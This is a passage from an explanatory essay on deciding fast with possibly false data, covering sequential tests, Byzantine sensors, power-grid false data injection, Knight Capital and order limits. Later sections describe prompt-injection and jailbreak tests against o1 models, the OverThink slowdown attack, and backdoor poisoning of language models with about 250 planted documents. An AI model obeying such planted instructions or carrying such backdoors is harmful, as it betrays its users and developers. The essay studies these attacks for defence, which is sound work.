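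A faster system could also check its own records. After the strike on the school, Palantir added functions to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag anything that might disqualify a target. According to a person familiar with the work, these functions have caught some anomalies. There are no figures on how many errors they miss or how many valid targets they wrongly flag. Commanders can also ignore an automatic warning, as the old mark for outdated records had already shown.

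The value of speed depends on the target. If a launcher will leave in ten minutes, commanders have to decide before then. The school building in Minab had been there since at least 2013, and analysts could have checked its use at any time in the years before the war. The deadline there came from the plan to strike so many sites at once. Commanders could have attacked the verified targets on the first day and left fixed sites with outdated records until someone had looked at a new image, while still keeping most of the surprise.

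## How much time a check needs and what it catches

Analysts had years to check the school in Minab, while a trading program has microseconds to check a price. Most systems fall in between, and their designers have to decide how much evidence to collect before acting. They can calculate this fairly exactly when reports are independent and nobody has falsified them. An adversary who supplies some of the data can make a check much slower, and extra time does not help at all against some false data.

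### Acting once enough reports agree

Suppose a system receives a claim, such as a report of an explosion, and then other sources confirm or deny it one at a time. Each source is right 80% of the time. The system can accept the claim as soon as confirmations outnumber denials by *k*, and reject it as soon as denials outnumber confirmations by *k*. This is faster than waiting for a fixed number of reports and following the majority, because the system can stop early when the first few reports agree.

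This is a simple case of the sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) sets out the theory. A second article, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (Wald, 1945), describes the general rule, which is to choose what risk of each kind of error to accept and then collect cases until the total evidence is strong enough to decide.

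In the example, each confirmation multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each denial divides them by 4. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false at the start, then

chance of error = 1 / (1 + 4ᵏ)

average number of reports = *k*(1 − 2 × chance of error) / 0.6

where 0.6 is the average amount by which each report moves the count towards the right answer.

| Lead required | Chance of error | Average number of reports | Fixed number of reports for an error no higher |
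|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.9% | 2.9 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.8 | 11 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 6.6 | 17 |

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the sequential probability ratio test.

Some tests take much longer than average. With a required lead of three, about 11% of tests are still undecided after seven reports and 5% after nine. A system with a firm deadline therefore needs a rule for unfinished tests.

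The starting odds also matter. If only one such claim in 100 is true, a lead of three gives the claim only a 39% chance of being true. The system would need a lead of seven to reach the same certainty as before. Unlikely claims therefore take longer to confirm, and they are often the ones on which a system has to act fastest.

### Copied and planted reports

These results hold only if the reports are independent. If two other websites copy every report, the software records three confirmations from one original source. That is enough for a lead of three, but the chance of error is 20% instead of 1.5%.

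Planted reports do more damage. Suppose an adversary wants the system to accept a false claim and plants a share *f* of the reports, all confirming it. Honest sources wrongly confirm the claim 20% of the time, so each report confirms it with probability 0.2 + 0.8*f*. The table shows the chance that the system accepts the claim.

| Share of planted reports | Lead of 1 | Lead of 2 | Lead of 3 | Lead of 4 |
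|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 5.9% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 36% | 24% | 15% | 9% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% | 84% |

When a fifth of the reports are planted, waiting for a larger lead still helps, but much less than before. When more than 37.5% are planted, waiting makes an error more likely, because a report is then more likely to be wrong than right. The calculation assumes that planted reports arrive evenly mixed with honest ones. An adversary who can post three confirmations before anyone else responds will always defeat a required lead of three.

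Honest sources can also make the same mistake without copying one another. According to a classical theorem, a jury's majority is almost certain to be right if the jury is large enough and its members are competent and independent. In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List object that jurors usually share the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading in 10% of cases, even a thousand careful jurors will tend to be wrong in those cases. In *Independent opinions?*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) distinguish four meanings of independence and argue that the right one depends on how people form their opinions, including what evidence they share.

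Language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A buyer who chooses the two best models to check each other may therefore get a less independent check than expected.

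When one model checks another, it can also miss errors that both make. Kim and colleagues used some models to grade others and found that each grader overestimated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same answer. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model takes advice from sources that are wrong equally often, it is misled most by the source whose errors match the wrong answers it already finds plausible.

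Voting does not solve this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but models that got a question wrong usually chose the same wrong option. The aggregator that resisted fake news in Wang and Saxena's trading test had an advantage over this kind of vote because its analysts looked at different data.

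### Sensors under an adversary's control

A designer can plan for false readings by assuming that an adversary controls some of the sensors. Li, Mo and Hao (2019), in *Game Theoretical Approach to Sequential Hypothesis Test with Byzantine Sensors*, calculated how much extra time a decision then takes ("Byzantine" is the usual computing term for a component that may send arbitrary false data). In their model, a system uses repeated readings from *s* sensors to decide between two possibilities, such as missile or no missile. An adversary controls *c* of the sensors and knows which possibility is true. The system knows *c* but not which sensors the adversary controls.

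In the best attack, the adversary makes one group of *c* sensors send readings that look like a missile when there is none. When there is a missile, it makes a different group of *c* sensors send readings that look like an empty sky. Either way, the first group appears to detect a missile and the second doesn't, so only the other *s* − 2*c* sensors provide any information. The system therefore loses the information from two sensors for each one the adversary controls.

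The best defence lets each sensor run its own sequential test and decides once *s* − *c* of them have reached the same answer. For very low error rates, the time this takes is proportional to

1 / (*s* − 2*c*)

With ten sensors, planning for one false sensor makes a decision take 25% longer than planning for none. Planning for three makes it take 2.5 times as long, and planning for four makes it take five times as long. If five of the ten are false, the system can never decide reliably. Protecting against more false sensors therefore slows decisions even when nobody is attacking.

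The analysis deliberately assumes the worst about what the adversary knows, but its assumption that the honest sensors are independent is optimistic. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) studies the similar problem of detecting a change quickly, and its method also needs an upper limit on the number of false sensors, which someone has to guess in advance. If ten sensors all run the same faulty software, as with the shared equipment behind the false missile warnings, that limit may need to be ten.

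### When waiting pays

Whether a system should wait for a check depends on what the delay costs. Let *p* be the chance that the data are true, *G* the gain from acting on true data at once, *L* the loss from acting on false data, and *d* the share of *G* that is lost by waiting for a perfect check. The average results are:

acting at once = *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*

waiting = *p*(1 − *d*)*G*

The second line contains no loss because a perfect check catches all false data. Subtracting one line from the other shows that the system should wait if

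(1 − *p*)*L* > *pdG*

The left side is the average loss the check prevents, and the right side is the average gain missed because of the delay. The table uses *G* = 100, *L* = 1,000 and *d* = 0.4.

| Chance that the data are true | Acting at once | Waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −10 | 54 | Wait |
| 95% | 45 | 57 | Wait |
| 97% | 67 | 58 | Act |
| 99% | 89 | 59 | Act |

The system should act rather than wait when *p* is above *L*/(*L* + *dG*), or about 96.2%. If waiting would lose only 1% of the gain (*d* = 0.01), the system should wait unless it is at least 99.9% sure. If waiting would lose the whole gain (*d* = 1), it should act when it is more than 90.9% sure, the same kind of rule as for braking when a pedestrian may be false. For a fixed building such as the school in Minab, *d* was probably close to zero.

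Real checks miss some false data and reject some true data. If a check catches a share *T* of false items and has a false alarm rate *F*, it is worth waiting for when

(1 − *p*)*TL* > *pG*(*d* + *F* − *dF*)

A check that catches half of the false items and wrongly rejects 5% of the true ones is not worth the wait at *p* = 0.95, because the left side is 25 and the right side is about 41. A perfect check that took just as long would be worthwhile, so a slow check has to be quite accurate to justify its delay.

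The same reasoning applies to choosing the lead required in a sequential test. Suppose half of all claims are true, and waiting for each report reduces the gain by 4% of its original value. With the same *G* and *L*, a required lead of one gives an average loss of about 62 per claim. Leads of two, three, four and five give average gains of about 12, 32, 35 and 33, so four is best. Choosing the length of an averaging window on a price feed is similar, but the length is usually the same for every price, however strong the evidence.

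### An adversary who knows the rule

A system usually estimates *p* from experience. If 970 of the last 1,000 urgent reports from a source were true, the estimate is 97%, and the system in the table acts at once. An adversary who works this out has a reason to plant false reports through that source. Twenty more false reports among the next 1,020 would reduce *p* to 95.1%. Waiting would then earn more on average than acting at once (57 per report versus 46). But the system would keep acting at once until it had detected enough of its mistakes to lower its estimate.

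An average also obscures that *p* is zero for the planted reports. The adversary can choose the claims that would cause the largest losses and release them when delay does the most harm, such as just before a market closes. An adversary can easily build up a good record by passing on true reports for months before sending a false one. A historical error rate measures how often the source was wrong by accident or under earlier attacks, so it is a poor guide to how often the source will be wrong once someone has studied the rule.

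Checking reports at random makes the rule harder to exploit. If the adversary gains *A* from a false report that nobody checks and loses *C* when caught, the attack stops paying once the share of reports checked exceeds

*A* / (*A* + *C*)

With *A* = 1,000 and *C* = 250, the system has to check 80% of reports. For someone who posts from a free anonymous account, *C* is close to zero, so the system would have to check almost everything. Random checks are more useful against those with something to lose, such as a licensed trading firm.

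### Consistent readings that are all false

A system that cannot wait for new reports can at least compare the data it already has. Electricity companies do this constantly, because faulty meters are common in a large grid. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* that an adversary can pass this comparison no matter how strict it is.

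Suppose three meters measure the same quantity and read 10, 10 and 14. The third reading is far from the average of 11.3, so the software detects a fault. If an adversary changes all three readings to 14, they match their average exactly and look more reliable than real readings, which would normally differ slightly.

In a real grid, the meters measure different things, but physical laws connect them. The control centre wants to know *n* quantities that describe the state of the grid, such as the voltage angle at each connection point, and receives *m* meter readings. A table of numbers *H*, calculated from the grid's layout, gives the readings that any state *x* should produce:

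*z* = *Hx* + meter errors

where *z* is the list of readings. The software finds the state *x̂* that fits the readings best and calculates the mismatch, *z* − *Hx̂*. If the mismatch is larger than random meter errors would explain, the software looks for bad readings, typically by removing the one that fits worst and trying again.

Now suppose an adversary wants to shift the estimated state by *c* and adds *Hc* to the readings. The best-fitting state becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the new mismatch is

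(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*) = *z* − *Hx̂*

The readings describe a possible state of the grid, but not the real one. The mismatch is exactly the same as before, so neither a lower alarm threshold nor more computing time would help.

An adversary who controls any *m* − *n* + 1 meters can always carry out such an attack. The readings must satisfy *m* − *n* independent consistency conditions, and an adversary who can change more readings than there are conditions can always find false values that satisfy them all. In the three-meter example, *m* = 3 and *n* = 1, so the formula gives three meters.

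An adversary who chooses which meters to corrupt can need far fewer of them. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on standard test grids, the largest with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters. With 299 unknown quantities, the formula guarantees that an attack is possible only with 824 meters. But each reading depends on only a few nearby quantities, so a local change affects few readings. Four well-chosen meters were enough to cause some undetected error, and an ordinary computer of the time found such a set in about 110 ms. Introducing a specific error into one chosen quantity took ten meters in most cases. When the researchers picked 30% of the meters at random, an attack was possible in about 60% of trials on this grid but about 10% on one with 118 connection points.

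The attack requires detailed knowledge of the grid, which companies generally keep secret, and access to the meters or their data. Liu and colleagues acknowledge both obstacles but argue that relying on them would be careless, since maps and satellite photographs reveal much of a grid's layout. Another limitation is that the simulations used a simplified, linear model of power flow.

### Protecting some of the readings

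Later defences add something the adversary cannot change. *Vulnerabilities of Smart Grid State Estimation against False Data Injection Attack* (2014) reviews one approach, protecting a carefully chosen set of meters. In the three-meter example, protecting one is enough. If that meter has to show the true value of 10, the adversary can produce only 10, 14 and 14, which disagree. In general, the protected meters must be able to determine the whole state by themselves, so a company needs at least *n* of them, which is at least 299 of the 1,122 meters in the largest test grid. According to the review, some of these defences also use the simplified model and may not carry over to the full equations.

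Detecting the disagreement does not show which readings are false. If the readings are 10, 14 and 14 and only the 10 is true, software that removes the reading furthest from the average discards the true one. *Data Attacks on Power Grids* (Deka, Baldick and Vishwanath, 2015) describes an attack that triggers the alarm on purpose so that the software discards correct data. This attack can work with little more than half as many false meters as an undetectable attack, and also on some grids where an undetectable attack is impossible. The software therefore has to give more weight to readings from protected meters.

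Another approach also checks data against how the grid normally behaves. *Detection of false data injection attacks in smart grids* (2018) uses graph signal processing, which analyses how values vary between neighbouring points of a network. A false change at one point may satisfy the physical equations but still look unusual next to the values around it. An adversary who spread the change smoothly over a region would presumably be harder to catch, though they would need access to more meters.

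### Repeating a judgement with added noise

The power-grid check compares readings with known physical laws, but an image classifier has no such laws to check against, and a change too small for a person to notice can alter its answer. One defence is randomized smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019. Software makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer.

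The method comes with a guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation *σ* and the most common answer has a probability of at least *q*, above one half, then no change to the image smaller than

*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*q*)

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹ converts the probability into a number of standard deviations, and *R* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixel values. The software has to estimate *q* from a limited number of noisy copies, so more copies give a stronger guarantee.

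The table assumes that brightness runs from 0 to 1, *σ* is 0.5, every copy gets the same answer and one evaluation takes a millisecond. Each guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence. The last column shows the permitted change when it is spread evenly over a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, measured in steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

| Evaluations | Time | Guaranteed radius *R* | Permitted change to every pixel value |
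|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 seconds | 0.75 | 0.5 steps |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 1.2 | 0.8 steps |
| 10,000 | 10 seconds | 1.6 | 1.1 steps |
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 1.9 | 1.3 steps |

A thousand times as much computing makes the guaranteed radius only about 2.5 times as large. An automated car has time for at most the check in the table's first row, and only if that check uses the car's whole time limit. The guarantee covers only small changes. A projected pedestrian or a false stop sign changes many pixels by a large amount, so none of the guarantees in the table cover it.

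Training a model on manipulated examples does most of the computing before a decision is due. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) describes an image model, trained this way on about five billion examples, that correctly classified 83.9% of ordinary images and 71% of images altered by a standard attack. But developers have to guess which kinds of manipulation to train on. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini said in 2024 that his field had written over 9,000 papers in ten years "and got nowhere".

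### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, can also use extra time. Zaremba and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, tested whether more reasoning made the company's o1-preview and o1-mini models harder to manipulate. They varied only the amount of reasoning and did not train the models against the attacks.

In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked block of text that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, add one to the correct answer or multiply the correct answer by seven. Some attacks filled the block with examples of wrong answers, while others used a second model that learned from up to 25 failed attempts. Stronger attacks succeeded more often, but for a given strength of attack, the success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. In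 a few tests, the rate rose at first, perhaps because a model that hardly reasons cannot follow the attacker's instructions either.

In the test closest to a system that reads outside data, researchers gave the model a factual question and a web page with the correct answer. They had added instructions to the page telling the model to reply "COMPROMISED". In most settings, enough reasoning reduced the attack's success rate to zero. This is good evidence that time helps a model recognise instructions it should not follow, but much weaker evidence that time helps it recognise false facts, because the correct answer was still on the page for comparison.

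Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules, without knowing how much reasoning it was using.

| Reasoning level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts before a success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Attacks from other levels that also worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The highest level of reasoning roughly doubled the number of attempts an attacker needed compared with the lowest, though the middle three levels were about equally hard to attack. Doubling the number gives limited protection against repeated attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker with 50 free attempts would succeed 99% of the time at the lowest level and 90% at the highest. More reasoning made little difference when the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could reword a forbidden request until answering it no longer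 clearly broke a rule.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, that smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 also benefit from longer reasoning. But when attackers could access the reasoning itself, longer reasoning consistently made the models less robust. This may be because each extra step is another chance to reveal something harmful. If that chance is 0.1% per step, the chance that at least one step does so is about 10% after 100 steps and 63% after 1,000. Hiding the reasoning reduces this risk but makes decisions harder to review.

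The benefit of extra reasoning also depends on the model's training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that extra reasoning helps more when the parts of a manipulated input resemble the model's training data. In its tests, models that were already robust gained the most from extra computing, and model size did not explain the difference. Light additional training on manipulated data may be a better first step than a longer time limit, because it makes later reasoning more effective. All of these tests used models that are no longer current, so the size of the benefit may have changed.

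### Inputs that slow a check down

If a check takes longer on difficult inputs, an adversary can try to slow it down. *OverThink* (2025) tested this by hiding irrelevant puzzles in text that a reasoning model would read while answering a question. The model spent its time on the puzzles but usually still gave the expected answer, so a user would have had little reason to suspect an attack. On three sets of questions, the amount of reasoning rose by up to 12, 27 and 46 times. It rose by up to 12.7 times in coding agents and 2.7 times when the input included images. Common defences, such as filtering or rephrasing the text, were largely ineffective.

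Suppose a model normally takes three seconds to check a report and has a deadline of 45 seconds. A twelvefold slowdown raises the time to 36 seconds, which is within the deadline, but a 46-fold slowdown raises it to 138 seconds, about three times the deadline.

Slowing a few reports can also delay all the others. If an adversary makes 1% of reports take 46 times as long, the average work per report rises by 45%. A computer that was busy 70% of the time would then receive work slightly faster than it could finish it, so its queue would keep growing and even unaltered reports would miss their deadlines.

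Wald's test is open to the same tactic. With sources that are right 80% of the time, reaching a required lead of three takes 4.8 reports on average. If an adversary plants denials of a true claim until they make up 37.5% of all reports, the average rises to nine. The adversary may not mind if the system eventually accepts the claim, as long as it does so too late.

The opposite attack makes a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that shortened o1-mini's reasoning and made it easier to manipulate, though o1-preview was more resistant. They suggest watching for unusually short reasoning, which is easy to measure. Unusually long reasoning is also worth watching for. At all but the lowest reasoning level, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in typical cases, apparently because it was stuck in unproductive loops.

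An owner can limit the delay by stopping the model after a fixed amount of reasoning. This prevents a backlog, but an adversary who can trigger the limit can choose which reports go through before the check is finished.

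## Limiting the damage when there is no time to check

A system that cannot finish checking an input before its deadline can still limit the damage if the input is false. It can approve its sources beforehand, cap the effect of any one unverified item, choose actions it can undo, or fall back to a safe state. The system applies these safeguards without knowing whether the data are true, so each also has some drawback when the data are true.

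### Caps on a single item

Suppose a false report leads a trading agent to put its whole $20,000 account into a stock that then falls 5%. The agent loses $1,000. If trades based on a single unverified report are capped at 10% of the account, the agent buys only $2,000 of the stock and loses $100. The cap reduces gains by the same factor, so the agent earns $100 instead of $1,000 when a true report is followed by a 5% rise.

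The owner can recover part of that gain by letting the agent invest the rest once an independent source confirms the report. The table assumes that the price can rise another 3% after the confirmation.

| Response to the report | Result if it is false | Result if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Invest everything at once | −$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Invest 10% and nothing more | −$100 | +$100 |
| Invest 10% at once and the rest on confirmation | −$100 | +$640 |
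| Wait for confirmation | $0 | +$600 |

If a share *p* of such reports is true, the average results in dollars are:

investing everything = 2,000*p* − 1,000

investing 10%, then the rest = 740*p* − 100

waiting = 600*p*

All three choices earn the same on average when *p* is about 71%. Above that, investing everything earns the most, and below it waiting does. An owner who knew *p* exactly and cared only about the average would therefore never choose the partial trade. The cap is useful because it limits the loss even when the owner's estimate of *p* is badly wrong, as it would be for a planted report.

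A cap on each item does not limit the total. Ten false reports could lead the agent to commit the whole account, 10% at a time. If the agent closed each position before opening the next, twenty false reports that each led to a 5% loss on the position would reduce an uncapped account to about $7,200 and a capped one to about $18,100. The owner therefore also needs a limit on the combined effect of all unverified items.

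Wang and Saxena propose a version in which a larger trade requires stronger evidence. A 10% cap would cut the typical order in their tests from $16,000 to $2,000. They expect developers to adopt such caps early because the change requires only an extra model call and a new format for the agent's output, but they did not test the idea. Even with a cap, many agents could make the same mistake at once. If 150,000 agents each placed a $2,000 order for the same stock, the orders would total $300 million.

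### Knight Capital, August 2012

On 1 August 2012 faulty software caused the US broker Knight Capital to lose more than $460 million. Knight had set a limit, but it was not connected to anything that could stop the firm's orders. A limit that stopped orders automatically would have contained the damage, and would have done the same if the cause had been false data.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes a failure in one of Knight's programs, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. A technician installed new code on seven of its eight servers but missed the last one, which still contained code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. A setting in some of the new orders activated the old code. In 2005, programmers had moved the function that counted completed trades, so the old code kept sending orders after it had bought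 or sold enough.

In about 45 minutes, Knight's system turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades in 154 stocks. This left Knight with unwanted holdings worth about $3.5 billion in 80 of the stocks and short positions worth about $3.15 billion in the other 74. Its eventual loss averaged about $170,000 per second of the incident.

The account that collected the unwanted trades had a limit of $2 million. Knight's positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so at that rate they would have passed the limit within the first second. If losses had stayed proportional to the positions, an automatic stop at $2 million would have reduced the loss to about $140,000. This estimate is rough because the pace of trading varied and some orders would have gone through before the stop took effect.

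An internal system sent 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but staff did not normally read such messages. Senior staff noticed the growing positions at the opening. Their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers then removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code there too and made the problem worse.

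Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million to corrupted data the previous October. After a weekend test, one trading desk kept using the test data to set prices on Monday morning, much as NORAD's simulated attack had entered its live warning system. Knight changed that desk's system and added a check of test data to a list of procedures. According to the SEC, Knight did not consider whether its other systems could stop erroneous orders.

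### Limits on orders before they reach the market

A US regulation already required Knight to have automatic limits. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010, and brokers had to begin complying in July 2011. Brokers with direct access to an exchange must have controls that are reasonably designed to block two kinds of orders:

- orders that would take a customer or the firm past a credit or capital limit set in advance
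- orders that appear to be mistakes, because their price or size is outside a set range or they duplicate earlier orders

The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. The rule is still in force, and these requirements appear unchanged since the Knight case. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

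Nobody seems to have published figures on how many bad orders such controls stop. A British case suggests they can prevent most of the damage and still let too much through. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but created an order for $444 billion. The bank's controls blocked $255 billion. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the order. UK regulators later fined the bank about £62 million, partly because it had no control that would have rejected the whole order.

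Order limits also do little to protect a customer who trades on false news. Thousands of agents may act on the same fake headline while each stays within its credit limit, and an exchange-wide halt may then be the only automatic limit left. When news is true, order limits disadvantage firms that want to make an unusually large trade, because they have to wait until someone raises the limit.

### Actions that can be undone

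Some early responses are easy to reverse. Bomber crews who have started their engines can shut them down, and a car that has braked gently can speed up again. In targeting, a commander can send a drone to look at a building before deciding whether to strike it.

The milder response can fail if the danger is real. In the earlier driving example, the car that brakes gently while it checks hits a real pedestrian, when braking hard at once would have stopped it in time. A mobile missile launcher might also leave before the drone arrives.

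Trades are only partly reversible. A trader can sell a share bought on false news, but only at the current price. Exchanges can cancel trades, but after Knight's error they did so in only six stocks, where prices had moved the most. The other party to a cancelled trade may already have resold the shares, so frequent cancellations would make all trades less reliable.

A cryptocurrency loan is usually irreversible once the borrower has withdrawn the money, so a lender that may need to cancel the loan has to delay the withdrawal.

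Undoing an action also requires someone to discover the mistake. A system can avoid depending on this by making its response expire. For example, a trading agent that bought shares because of a report could sell them after an hour if no independent source had confirmed it. It would also sell when a true report took longer than an hour to confirm.

### Safe states

A safe state is a condition that a system enters when it runs out of time or its data cannot be trusted. A trading program might cancel its waiting orders and stop trading, while a lending platform might stop making loans. If the data are true, the system misses whatever it would have gained by continuing.

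The right safe state depends on the situation. A trader who owns shares outright can often safely do nothing, but one who has borrowed heavily may lose everything if prices keep falling. Knight's engineers thought returning to the earlier software would help, but they needed to disconnect the program from the market. The SEC found that the firm had given its staff no clear guidance on when to do that. Operators should therefore test their fallback in advance.

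False data can also make a system choose the wrong fallback. In October 2023, a robotaxi operated by Cruise hit a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path. The robotaxi stopped, but then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. A review commissioned by Cruise found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. The car should have stayed where it was, although pulling over is often safer than blocking a lane.

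An adversary may even want to trigger the safe state. In the summer of 2023, protesters in San Francisco stopped robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. A car that drove on with its view blocked would be far more dangerous than one that stopped, so a designer cannot just remove the fallback. The operator can reduce the disruption by having someone available to move the car, but must pay that person even on days when nothing goes wrong.

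### Approved sources and signed data

The owner of a trading agent can check sources in advance, taking weeks to decide which ones the agent may use and how much each may influence a trade. When a report arrives, the agent only has to look up its source. However, the agent will ignore true reports from sources nobody has approved. In April 2013, an agent that accepted only official agency accounts would have ignored the two reporters whose tweets first exposed the false AP report.

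A digital signature lets software confirm that a message came from an approved source. The source keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. Its software reduces the message to a short fingerprint and signs the fingerprint with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, and changing even one character of the message makes the check fail. The message also needs a signed time or serial number so that the receiving software can recognize an old message if an adversary sends it again.

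Checking a common type of signature takes tens of microseconds, which is negligible for a car or a news reader but too long for the CME feed, whose packets can arrive only microseconds apart. Codes based on a secret that the sender and receiver share are much faster to check, but the receiver can also create them, so the receiver can't use them to prove to anyone else who sent a message.

If AP had signed its tweets with a secret key kept separate from its Twitter account, the hackers could not have signed the false one with the password they stole, and the missing signature could have exposed it. A signature would not have helped in April 2025, when Reuters itself published a false report and could have signed it. As Wang and Saxena put it, "a signature binds origin, not truth". A camera can likewise sign a genuine photo of a projected image of a pedestrian.

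Wang and Saxena suggest that agents act only on claims signed by the company concerned, for example through an official filing. This would keep agents from acting on a stranger's invented report of a chief executive's arrest. But the first true reports of an arrest would also be unsigned, and a company may be slow to confirm bad news about itself. Wang and Saxena also acknowledge that the infrastructure for this does not exist yet.

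A provenance record can cover more steps than a single signature. Under the Content Credentials standard, cameras and editing programs can attach a signed record of how an image was made and edited. A missing record is weak evidence of a fake, because many genuine images have none and some websites remove them. A provenance record for the 2026 report on the Chinese ship's cargo would have shown that the chatbot was involved.

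### Poisoned documents in training data

Developers face no decision deadline when they check training data, but a large language model learns from far more text than people can read. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how many planted documents an attacker would need to poison a model. The study was a collaboration between the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

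The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Each model's training data included 100, 250 or 500 documents that trained it to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase, a behavior called a backdoor.

The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 planted documents, but 100 were not enough. The larger models had trained on much more clean text, so the planted documents made up about 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. A developer who tolerates a fixed percentage of untrusted text may therefore be accepting more risk as the dataset grows.

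The study tested a simple behaviour, producing gibberish, and its largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours, so an ExecutiveGov article's claim that 250 documents can affect a model "of any size" goes beyond the evidence. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that usually follows. In a separate experiment, further training on clean data gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

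The later paper *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that planted behaviour could survive further training on clean data in models of up to four billion parameters, although most of its tests used a much larger share of poisoned text, 0.1%.

The amount of clean data can also matter. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) studied fine-tuning, where developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. With 500 poisoned examples, adding enough clean data weakened the planted behaviour. With 1,500, the highest success rate in each run stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. Adding clean data may therefore help against a small attack but fail against one three times as large.

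Anthropic calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to choose the documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which may be harder than writing them. But Hu and colleagues found that their poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so a developer would have to look specifically for hidden behaviour.

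### Official guidance on AI data

In May 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partners including agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published guidance called *AI Data Security*. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, it recommends verifying where data comes from when collecting it and running quality controls to guard against poisoning. It also recommends signing changes to trusted data, restricting access, encrypting data and reassessing the risks regularly.

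The guidance covers websites that change owners. A dataset may be a list of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired address and replace its contents before a developer downloads them. The developer can detect the change if the list's creator stored a fingerprint of each page. The fingerprints would not reveal 250 documents that were already malicious when they were added to the list.

Organisations can ignore the guidance without penalty, and there seems to be no published comparison of attack rates between those that follow it and those that do not. Its advice on signatures and access control rests on long experience in computer security. There is less evidence that quality controls can find a few hundred carefully written documents among billions. The checks also exclude some good data whose origin nobody can establish.

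### Legal duties for weapons and high-risk systems

Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the main US policy on autonomous weapons does not cover software that only recommends targets. The table compares that policy with their proposals and the European Union's AI Act.

| Policy | Systems covered | Relevant requirements | Status in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
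| Pentagon Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons | Human judgement over the use of force, realistic testing | In force; revised in 2023 |
| Rosen and Anderson-Samways | Military decision support systems | A named responsible person, review of every target, records of the system's reasoning | Proposal |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk civilian systems | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

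The 2023 version of the directive requires weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every shot. The Pentagon must test the weapons against opponents who adapt and use realistic countermeasures, which should include false signals. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must stop or ask its operator for further input. This is a safe state, though it may let a real target escape. The Pentagon publishes little about its tests and reviews, so outsiders cannot tell how many unsafe weapons the directive has stopped.

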